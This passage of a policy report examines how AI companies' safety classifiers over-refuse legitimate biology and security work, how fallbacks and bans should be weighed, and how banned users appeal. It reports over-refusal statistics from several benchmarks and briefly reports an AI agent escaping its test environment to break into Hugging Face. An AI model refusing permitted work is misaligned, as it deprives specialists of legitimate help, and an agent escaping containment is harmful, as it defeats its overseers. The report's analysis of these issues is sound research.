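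Supporters of wide margins can reply that both of those fractions grow as models improve. If Fable 5 offers help that attackers can't find elsewhere, as Anthropic believes, blocked attackers can't get the same help by switching models, so *h* stays high until other models catch up.

The margin doesn't have to be the same for every topic, because the threshold depends on the harm, which can vary from case to case. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which introduces a test of how well models balance safety and usefulness, starts from the view that the vast majority of AI use in biology is legitimate and only a narrow slice of knowledge needs protection, so a wide margin around that slice is much easier to defend than one around all of biology.

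### What a wide margin costs

A fallback also harms some users more than others. A pupil who gets a slightly worse explanation of cell division loses almost nothing. If the same fallback does 1,000 units of harm to a drug developer, the threshold in the first example rises from 0.1% to 50%.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse protein-design work, which is useful in drug development. It contains 47 sets of three prompts that keep the task the same but change the protein, which comes from a harmless human source, from a more dangerous organism, or from a toxin or one of the most tightly regulated pathogens. The researchers gave each prompt to 19 models, five times each. The table gives four models' refusal rates for the least and most dangerous proteins.

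| Model | Harmless human proteins | Toxins and the most regulated pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% |

Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, refusals of harmless work more than doubled, while refusals of the riskiest work stayed at 100%. On these two groups of prompts, no weighting of false positives against missed harmful requests makes the newer version better. The cost rule can justify extra false positives only when they add safety. Anthropic could fairly answer that a test on which both versions score 100% can't show an improvement, such as better handling of disguised requests. On the middle group of prompts, refusals rose slightly, from 91.5% to 96.2%.

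Grok 4.20 scored highest on the researchers' preferred measure, which subtracts the refusal rate for harmless prompts from the rate for the riskiest ones. But this measure gives equal weight to wrongful refusals and missed dangerous requests. If a missed dangerous request is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, Opus 4.7 does less total harm than Grok once more than about one request in 250 is dangerous. If it is a million times as bad, the break-even point is about one in 250,000. Which model is better therefore depends on how common dangerous requests are and how much harm a missed one does, and the benchmark measures neither. The riskiest prompts also describe legitimate research, so refusing them is not always correct.

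A refusal in this kind of work can block more than one answer. Researchers increasingly let a model run a chain of tools, and Weidener and colleagues note that a refusal at any step ends the whole chain. Falling back to a weaker model would do less harm, as long as that model can continue the task.

Separate classifiers may cause some over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests that look harmful. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a test of over-refusal on Claude Opus 5, a classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts and the model itself refused another 6.2%. If ordinary traffic is similar, Anthropic could remove most of Opus 5's over-refusals by changing the classifier, without retraining the model.

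AI models refuse some legitimate security work because defenders have to use attackers' vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a US college competition where students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused or gave only vague help in 12.2% of cases. For system hardening, which means closing off weak points before an attacker finds them, the figure was 43.8%. Students who said they were authorised were refused more often than those who didn't (21.8% against 11.6%). The researchers suspect that models treat such statements as a trick, because attackers make them too.

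These percentages come from 2024 models that did the refusing themselves, so they don't carry over to today's classifiers, but the underlying problem remains. In July 2026, an AI agent built with OpenAI's technology escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SC Media reports that the attacker took more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which required submitting large amounts of real attack code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run.

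Safety researchers face the same difficulty, because testing an AI company's safeguards means sending the requests that its classifiers are meant to stop. Anthropic relies on such testers and has set up a programme for reporting ways around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Banning accounts after a few flags would lock out some of the people who find these weaknesses.

If a company blocks users too often, they can switch to other models, some of which have hardly any safeguards. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that any well-behaved model should refuse, and tried each prompt five times per model. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 each refused once in 75 attempts. A legitimate biologist creates no danger by switching to one of these models, but demand from such users helps the less guarded models spread. A developer can't watch for misuse of a model that people run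 on their own computers. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall treats the growing popularity of Chinese downloadable models as a sign of how little developers' own safeguards can control.

The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence of drift than it first appears, because running its own model also kept the attacker's data and stolen passwords inside the company. For both reasons, Hugging Face now recommends having such a model ready before an attack.

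Lost trust is harder to measure. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who described using leading AI models for bioengineering in May 2026 as a daily experience of frustration. People who see a safeguard block obviously harmless work may stop believing it is there for a good reason, and may then oppose other safeguards that are justified.

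The best answer to all these harms is to let legitimate specialists through by another route, so that a wide margin for everyone else does much less harm. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told AsiaOne (*Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, 2026) that AI companies should rethink who gets access to what "rather than abandon safety". OpenAI gave Hugging Face access through its programme for trusted users within days of the disclosure. Anthropic's verification programmes serve the same purpose, and the one for security teams covers several models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

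Critics can reply that Hugging Face got access only after it needed it. A company under attack can't wait for its application to be approved, and it may not have known beforehand that it would have to apply. Approval also doesn't cover everyone who does the work. For example, OpenAI limits trusted access in managed workspaces to approved internal users, so a security firm can't pass it on to its customers. Wide margins are therefore easiest to defend when a flag triggers only a fallback, the model can do something other models can't, and a specialist can get approval before an emergency.

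### How far the comparison with abuse images goes

Only police and a few organisations with legal permission may possess known CSAM. If a service correctly matches a file to a well-checked list, the service can tell that the file is illegal without knowing anything about its owner. The owner may still be innocent, as Mark Russo was when he unpacked a research dataset.

No comparable list could exist for questions about biology. A student, a vaccine developer and someone planning an attack might all ask how a virus enters human cells, and the same answer would be harmless in two cases and dangerous in one. These questions are more like the fathers' medical photos, where the right decision depended on why someone had taken the picture. AI companies should therefore expect errors like those of the classifiers that look for new abuse images, not the accuracy of exact hash matching.

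Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well AI models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Its first version covers only areas, such as child safety, where the harms are almost universally condemned and the requests have no legitimate use. It leaves out areas such as data privacy, where context matters more. This version gives more weight to refusing than to helping, which is reasonable when nobody has a good reason to ask but would be a poor guide to virology questions that a vaccine developer and an attacker might both ask.

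The penalties differ too. A user whom Fable 5 diverts still gets an answer, whereas Mark lost his whole account and came under police investigation. Mark's case therefore doesn't show that an AI company must be nearly certain before it withholds an answer. But bans should have a lower false-positive rate than fallbacks. When OpenAI suspends a whole organisation's access to a model over suspicious activity, the organisation is closer to Mark's situation than to that of a user who got a weaker answer.

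Small penalties can also add up for AI users in a way they don't in image scanning. Most parents will never have a photo flagged, but a specialist may trigger the same AI classifier throughout the day. In the invented units, 20 wrong fallbacks a day over 230 working days add up to 4,600, nearly as much as a wrongful police report.

### Ten flags from the same work

Companies often wait for several flags before they take stronger action, as Apple planned to do with its threshold of 30 matches. This protects people only if the classifier's errors are independent, and its errors on a specialist's requests are not. A virologist's requests resemble each other, so whatever made the classifier wrongly flag the first will probably make it wrongly flag the tenth.

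Campbell and colleagues found this pattern in the students' requests. For each prompt, they looked at the ten most similar prompts. Models had refused 32.7% of these when the original prompt was refused and 12.3% when it was answered.

Ten flags on an account are much stronger evidence if they are independent than if they share a cause. Suppose that one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and that an attacker's account is ten times as likely to be flagged as an innocent user's. If the ten flags were independent, each would multiply the odds by ten, and the odds that the account belongs to an attacker would be about 100,000 to one. If all ten have the same cause, innocent or guilty, they count as a single flag, and the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is only about one in 10,000.

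Real flags will usually fall between these extremes. Another invented example, for a service with a million accounts, shows the uses and limits of a count.

| Account holders | Number | With ten or more flags in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 10 |
| Virologists and security testers | 1,000 | 500 |
| Everyone else | 998,990 | Almost none |

The flag count is useful because it clears nearly everyone, but only 2% of the 510 remaining accounts belong to attackers. By the thresholds in the original example, that is more than enough for a fallback but far below the 17% needed for a ban. Raising the limit to 20 flags might not help, because it would still catch the busiest virologists and might miss the more careful attackers.

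OpenAI's help page for GPT-5.6 describes a fairly mild response to repeated flags. If many recent cybersecurity or biology requests from an account look risky, OpenAI may run extra checks on every request from that account, whatever the subject. OpenAI says that a notice about these checks does not by itself mean it has found a violation. The checks are temporary, but new activity that looks risky can extend them, so they may not end for someone whose job produces such requests every day.

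Two people can each collect ten flags, one by rewriting the same blocked request again and again, the other by sending ten ordinary requests about ten samples. A reviewer who reads the requests in order could often tell them apart.

Facts from outside the conversation help even more, because they don't share the classifier's error. Suppose the company verifies 460 of the 500 flagged specialists and no attacker gets through verification. Ten of the 50 remaining accounts, or 20%, belong to attackers, which is just enough to justify a ban in the original example. The other 40 belong to innocent specialists who couldn't verify themselves, and the same ten flags now put them at greater risk of losing their accounts.

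## What review and appeal do people banned from AI services get, and what would serve them?

An innocent specialist who loses an AI account after repeated flags can appeal to the company that closed it. Anthropic publishes how many people appeal and how many succeed. OpenAI publishes no comparable figures, according to No AI Lockout, an anonymous website about such bans. Evidence about OpenAI's appeals comes mainly from its help pages, press reports and complaints on its forum.

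### What Anthropic's appeal figures count

From January to June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans (Anthropic, 2026). The table also covers the previous three half-years.

| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Overturns per appeal | Overturns per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
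| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the latest half-year, bans and appeals rose about eightfold, but overturns rose about 25-fold. Anthropic published no explanation with the figures. Its software may have made more mistakes, its reviewers may have become more willing to correct them, or a single fault may have closed many accounts that Anthropic later reopened together. Better reviewing and worse software would both raise the number of overturns, so the increase alone doesn't show whether users are better off.

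The rows may not count the same kinds of ban. In February and August 2025, Anthropic described bans as a response to violations of its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with its models. In January 2026, it added breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported countries to that description. Its help page on appeals lists creating an account from an unsupported location as one ground for a ban. Someone banned for that may never have asked Claude anything dangerous, yet the ban is correct under the rules. The published totals don't separate such bans from bans for misuse.

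The 10.6% success rate covers only people who appealed, and there was only one appeal for every 29 bans, so it doesn't show what share of all bans were mistakes. That share could be much lower, because an innocent person has more reason to appeal than a spammer with a thousand accounts. It could also be higher, because reviewers sometimes uphold wrongful bans, as Google's did twice with Mark.

Using the other percentage, 0.37%, as the error rate means assuming that everyone who never appealed was correctly banned. Some of them will have given up or switched to a competitor's model instead. Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 accounts in six months if the overturned bans were its only mistakes, and 1.2 million if 10.6% of all bans were wrong. The true number could lie outside that range, since Anthropic may have overturned some bans to give people a second chance.

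A random audit would resolve most of the uncertainty about how many bans are wrongful. Anthropic could draw 2,000 bans at random, whether or not anyone had appealed, and have experienced staff review each one again. If they found 40 mistakes, the error rate would be about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5% to 2.7%. That would imply between 170,000 and 310,000 wrongful bans in the half-year, a far narrower range than the appeal figures allow.

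Such a sample would provide almost no information about child-safety bans, because it would contain so few. Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports in the same period, and even if each led to a separate ban, a sample of 2,000 would include only two or three. These bans need a separate sample because they carry the most damaging accusation.

### How AI companies find and report CSAM

Anthropic compares images that people upload to its products with hashes of known CSAM, and uses a classifier to look for new material. Of its 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matches and 2,018 from the classifier. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or similar dangers to a child. These figures leave 254 reports unaccounted for.

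The classifier therefore produced about 13% of the reports, and mistakes like those in the two fathers' cases are most likely among these. Anthropic's figures don't show how many of the 2,018 a person checked first, or how many turned out to be wrong.

Anthropic's figures for the three previous half-years are much smaller, at 421, 613 and 5,005, but they count pieces of content, not reports. The increase to 5,005 came in the first period for which Anthropic mentioned classifiers. It may reflect more searching, more users or more abuse, but the totals don't show which.

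OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes similar tools. The company uses hashes from its own child-safety team and from Thorn, a nonprofit that makes detection software, and runs Thorn's classifier on uploads to find new material. It uses other classifiers to analyze the context of a conversation. OpenAI reports all the CSAM it finds, and all requests to create it, to NCMEC and immediately bans the accounts. Its experts review content only after a classifier has flagged it.

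It is less clear whether a person always reviews the case before a ban. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes a mix of automated detection and human review, but OpenAI promises only that its team "may review flagged content". That commitment is too weak for an accusation this serious.

According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent NCMEC 126,597 reports covering 126,226 pieces of content in the first half of 2026. That was 69% more than the 75,027 reports it sent a year earlier, but it does not mean there were 69% more offenders. OpenAI says it may report the same user or file more than once, and that the total includes follow-up reports on serious cases. OpenAI's total is also more than eight times Anthropic's, but the two companies differ in size and in what they report, so the gap is not evidence that OpenAI's users behave worse.

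Police may also struggle to interpret such reports. NCMEC's *The work never stops* counts more than 133,000 reports in 2025 that were connected to generative AI but contained too little information to show how anyone had used it. An officer reading one of these can't tell whether the suspect uploaded an abuse image, tried to create one, or wrote something that software misclassified.

### The mistakes OpenAI has admitted

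OpenAI acknowledged on its status page that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". IsDown's *Some users may experience issues accessing ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) dates the incident to 5 June. OpenAI said it had restored access and was still correcting subscriptions and credits. It did not explain the fault or say how many people it had locked out.

A separate fault on 25 June cancelled a small number of subscriptions by mistake, according to Pulsetic's *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #4932* (2026). Forum users sometimes describe waves of bans in June, but OpenAI has acknowledged wrongful suspensions only for the earlier date.

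The best-documented individual case began on 23 October. A security researcher known as log4j had been reverse engineering a Samsung television's software to learn how it worked. Two days after log4j wrote about it publicly, OpenAI closed the researcher's account for "Cyber Abuse", cutting off access to about $500 in credit. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) reports that OpenAI restored the account after 11 days and apologised by email for having "incorrectly deactivated" it.

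*'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) describes other users who received warnings or lost access after asking Codex to examine hardware or even their own code. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, wrote that these blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries" and that OpenAI does not prohibit reverse engineering. When he wrote this in late October, the researcher log4j was still locked out and did not get the account back for about another week.

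Anthropic's classifiers also flag reverse engineering, but the consequence is milder. When they flag a request to Fable or Opus 5.5 for cybersecurity, the system reruns it on the older Opus 4.8, and the session stays there until the user switches back (Cornelißen 2026, *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus*, citing Anthropic's documentation). The switch did not always help, since Koebler quotes users who complained that Claude was refusing such work altogether. Still, someone examining a television would much rather use an older model for an afternoon than be locked out of their account for 11 days.

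A larger round of suspensions followed at OpenAI in November. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), another Chinese report, describes complaints concentrated among people who had resold access, shared accounts or subscribed through countries with lower subscription prices. OpenAI had recently limited how many paid accounts could use one device or payment card, so many of these suspensions may have been correct under its rules. Others who complained said they had used only their own account, and only for ordinary purposes. OpenAI had published no explanation when the report appeared.

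### What OpenAI's appeal rules offer

As of June 2026, OpenAI asked users with deactivated accounts to appeal through a link in the deactivation email or an online form, and to add any context about their use of the account. Users who suspected that someone else had accessed the account could give dates and details of unauthorised charges. OpenAI promised to answer "as promptly as possible" but set no deadline.

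OpenAI warns users before banning them for some violations. According to OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?*, a warning gives users a chance to change course, and they can appeal it. OpenAI immediately bans people it accuses of a CSAM offence, so they don't get this chance.

OpenAI's forum contains many complaints about how appeals work in practice. Nobody has verified these first-person accounts, and a guilty user could write the same post as an innocent one. OpenAI's staff usually can't answer them in public without revealing private information. The complaints can still show where the process might fail.

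Two of the complaints concern child safety. In *Manual Review Request* (2026), yongshin says the flagged account belonged to someone in South Korea who was studying for a national licensing examination, with notes on subjects such as paediatrics, forensic medicine and the duty to report child abuse. The user says OpenAI refused the appeal without identifying the conversation that caused the ban. Staff replied that they had passed the case to a specialist team.

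alabunskiy, in *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, says a company lost access that it used only for three demonstrations on its website. The writer suspects that somebody stole the key that gives software access to the account. If so, the classifier may have correctly identified abuse by the thief. The company could have looked for the theft if OpenAI had told it roughly when the offending requests arrived, but it says it received only a standard refusal.

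Other users say OpenAI admitted a mistake but did not reopen the account. In *Help! Banned (API + everything) > OpenAI Recognized Their Error*, a doctoral student in AI security describes losing an account over a "Cyber Abuse" flag. A specialist later wrote that OpenAI had "incorrectly issued a warning", but the student remained locked out and believed an automatic final decision was blocking the correction. The user in *Account Deactivated* (2026) says OpenAI promised to restore access, then two days later upheld a "warning", even though the account was closed.

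Another complaint, *Pro 5x account deactivated on 2026/06/26* (2026), describes an appeal that was refused almost immediately. A later reply rejected it for missing a 180-day time limit, although OpenAI had closed the account only four days before. The user also suggests that a classifier could flag material the account holder has never looked at, because a coding agent may open logs, test data or other people's files while it works. Image scanning does not raise this possibility. The account holder could not explain such a flag without knowing which task it came from.

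In *Account Deactivated*, rvarella received a ban email on 5 June, the day of the fault, and assumed the two were connected. OpenAI's staff confirmed the fault and suggested a second appeal, but rvarella replied that the system would not accept one. Staff then said that the responsible team had reviewed the account, that the ban stood, and that they could say nothing more about the reason.

Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, also blamed the June fault and claimed that people who had appealed before OpenAI fixed it could no longer get their accounts back. Staff contradicted him, replying that OpenAI had banned him a day before the mass suspensions and that specialists had manually reviewed his case. They also confirmed that support staff cannot reopen a final decision. That rule may be reasonable when the earlier review was sound, but it leaves no recourse for someone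 whose final refusal resulted from a fault.

### Proving one's purpose before a flag

Security specialists can avoid some of these disputes by having OpenAI verify them in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the verification programme in February and acknowledged that the company's safeguards might affect legitimate security work while it adjusted them. By June, OpenAI offered three levels of access to GPT-5.5.

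| Access | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|
| Standard | Reviewing and repairing code, planning defences |
| Trusted Access | Confirming vulnerabilities, analysing malware, building detection tools |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, with stronger verification | Authorised attack tests, including writing exploits |

Organisations and individuals can apply if they will be working on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI may ask applicants for proof of identity and details of their security experience, planned tasks and workspace. Approval is not automatic, and approved users can still trigger safeguards.

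OpenAI's access conditions leave out some legitimate users. Security firms can't pass their access on to customers, and they must keep this work in a workspace that serves no customers. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity generally, which favours an established security team over someone repairing an abandoned baby monitor, though the repair may be just as harmless. OpenAI listed reverse engineering among the higher-risk tasks that may need the most specialised access, so a hobbyist could face the most demanding check.

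Some researchers also have reasons to stay anonymous. The reports on log4j give only a pseudonym, and an identity check would require revealing the real name, at least to OpenAI. For others, the main obstacle will be that they don't think of their work as cybersecurity until a classifier flags it.

Approval may not protect an account from other kinds of flag. One of the people who complained in November said he belonged to OpenAI's cyber access programme and signed in with a physical security key, according to 凤凰网科技's *ChatGPT突现账号停用风波 含200美元Pro用户在内多人被封* (2026). He suspected he was suspended for connecting through several countries, but OpenAI did not confirm this. If he was right, one part of the company treated his connections as suspicious after another had verified his identity.

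Anthropic's verification programme for biologists probably favours well-known institutions too. An established laboratory can show who employs its researchers and who supervises their safety more easily than a student, a freelance consultant or a patient reading about a rare infection can provide similar evidence. Verification therefore works best for the professionals whom wrongful blocks harm most, while everyone else still depends on fallbacks and appeals.

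### Which AI services EU law covers

The Digital Services Act gives people banned from social networks the right to a statement of reasons, an internal complaint and an outside review. But the rights to complain and to seek outside review apply only to online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store users' information and spread it to the public. A chatbot used for private conversations does not clearly fit this definition, because nobody else sees them.

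The duty to give reasons applies more broadly, to any hosting service, meaning one that stores information at a user's request. An AI service that saves chats might qualify, but the company could argue that its main service is generating answers and that storing them is a minor part.

Companies already accept that the Act covers some of what they do. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within it. The overview does not list them, though it describes blocking illegal web addresses in search results. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* covers moderation decisions and appeals. OpenAI files its annual report partly under Article 24(1), which applies to online platforms. The clearest candidates for that category are its forum and its public store of GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users build.

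So a European whose public GPT is removed from the store has a much stronger claim to outside review than one banned over private chats. The stronger claim should go to people like the medical student, who lost a whole account over something nobody else had seen.

In October 2025, the European Commission was considering whether to designate ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act (Brandstätter, 2025, *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*). Designation would bring stricter duties on transparency and risk, but it would not by itself let banned users appeal to an outside body, because the Act gives that right to users of platforms, not search engines.

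European data-protection law may help banned users recover lost work, since it generally entitles people to a copy of their personal data even after a company has closed their account, but it does not entitle them to get the account back.

In Australia and the UK, OpenAI invites complaints and judges them itself. OpenAI's *The Australian Online Safety Act* says that users can appeal decisions that followed automated detection, and that complex cases may take longer. OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* offers a form for people who think the company has used automated detection in breach of its own terms.

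### Seven safeguards

Better classifiers would reduce wrongful bans, but companies can already limit the damage these bans do. Each of these safeguards would have helped in a case that the company, a regulator or a reporter has documented.

| Safeguard | Documented failure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible steps before a ban | OpenAI closed log4j's account over a lawful project | Some guilty users keep limited access for longer |
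| A stated reason | Meta never told Lucia which post had broken its rule | Abusers learn something about detection |
| A way to supply context | Users could not attach documents to Meta's appeals | Staff must check documents that may be fake |
| A fresh reviewer | Google refused Mark again after police had cleared him | More staff time |
| Tested restoration | Discord's bans stayed in force after its reviewers had cleared the pictures | Engineering work |
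| Data export | Google permanently deleted Mark's account | A thief could take the data, or illegal files could be returned |
| Published audits | Anthropic's overturns don't reveal its error rate | Staff time, and embarrassment |

For cybersecurity and biology, a fallback already provides the reversible step. A company can add a short pause or extra checks for someone who keeps trying, and close the account only after a person has read the requests in order.

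Child-safety flags are harder to handle, because no company can let someone continue uploading what may be CSAM. The company can still temporarily block uploads and image generation while leaving old text conversations readable. It should save the evidence before telling the user, and it would still have the same duty to report. If a reviewer has opened the file and it plainly shows abuse, the company has no reason to delay a ban. The temporary block is for cases that rest on a new classifier flag, an uncertain age or a possible theft of the account.

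The objection to stating reasons is serious. Someone who learns exactly which file or phrase triggered a detector also learns something about what did not trigger it, and can use that to avoid detection next time. OpenAI and Anthropic face organised groups that would collect such notices from many accounts and compare them.

But an innocent person can manage with much less detail. The user who complained about the 180-day reply asked only for the policy category, an approximate time and the product involved. A company could also say whether it had flagged an upload, a request or an answer, and whether a person had reviewed it. None of this reveals a threshold or identifies a listed image. AI companies already disclose more than this to potential attackers whenever they use a visible fallback, because the user learns immediately which request triggered it. A single notice after a ban is far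 less useful for finding a classifier's limits.

If giving a banned user even a general reason would be risky, the company could give the full details to a reviewer outside the original team. The reviewer should judge the case before seeing the earlier verdict, because a verdict easily swayed the radiologists in the mammogram experiment. The reviewer also needs authority to reopen a decision the company has called final, if new evidence or a technical fault emerges.

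The number of reviewers needed depends on who gets this review. At 15 minutes each, Anthropic's 398,000 appeals would take about 100,000 hours. If one person works 800 hours in half a year, that would require about 125 full-time reviewers, many of whom would spend their time reviewing spam accounts.

A company could start by having fresh reviewers hear appeals from people accused of crimes against children. If the people behind Anthropic's 15,079 reports appealed at the same rate as other banned users, there would be about 530 appeals in half a year. Two reviewers could each spend an hour on every appeal, which would take less than two people's working time. If the accused appealed ten times as often, 13 people could do the work. A large AI company can afford that, even with shorter shifts to protect staff who have to look at abuse images.

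The company should test whether account restoration works. Staff could ban a set of test accounts, clear them, and check that sign-in, saved work, credits and subscriptions all return. They should also check each day's successful appeals for accounts that are still closed. After a fault like the one on 5 June, the company should reopen every ban and refused appeal from the affected period, including those it had called final, so that people who appealed quickly are no worse off than people who waited.

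When a user is wrongly banned for child-safety reasons, police may also have received a report about them. Reopening the account doesn't correct that report. OpenAI already sends NCMEC follow-up reports in serious cases, and NCMEC must now pass on supplemental data. A company that overturns such a ban should therefore send a follow-up report through NCMEC to tell investigators that it has withdrawn its accusation.

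Anthropic offers banned users better access to their data than several OpenAI users describe. People banned by Anthropic can still sign in to appeal, download their data or delete the account, although it may restrict the download depending on the violation. OpenAI's staff directed rvarella to a separate privacy portal, and the user with the 180-day reply says this portal would not provide an export. A company accusing someone of a CSAM offence has good reason to withhold images, but much less reason to withhold code and business documents once it has checked that the person asking owns the account.

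Audits raise a privacy problem because someone has to read conversations that no one has complained about. Small samples limit the intrusion, and 2,000 cases are enough for a useful estimate. Child-safety audits also face legal limits. OpenAI points out that US law forbids testing AI models with CSAM, even simulated CSAM, and it supports a New York bill that would protect responsible detection work. An audit of past decisions needs no new test material, and staff the company already authorises to review such files could do the first round. NCMEC's arrangement with Concentrix is a possible model for an outside check.

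A company that publishes an honest error rate will attract bad headlines that a competitor can avoid by publishing nothing. Anthropic already takes some of that risk by reporting 42,000 overturns, while OpenAI's totals don't expose it to the same criticism. Regulators could remove the disadvantage by requiring every large AI service to publish audited error rates for each kind of ban.
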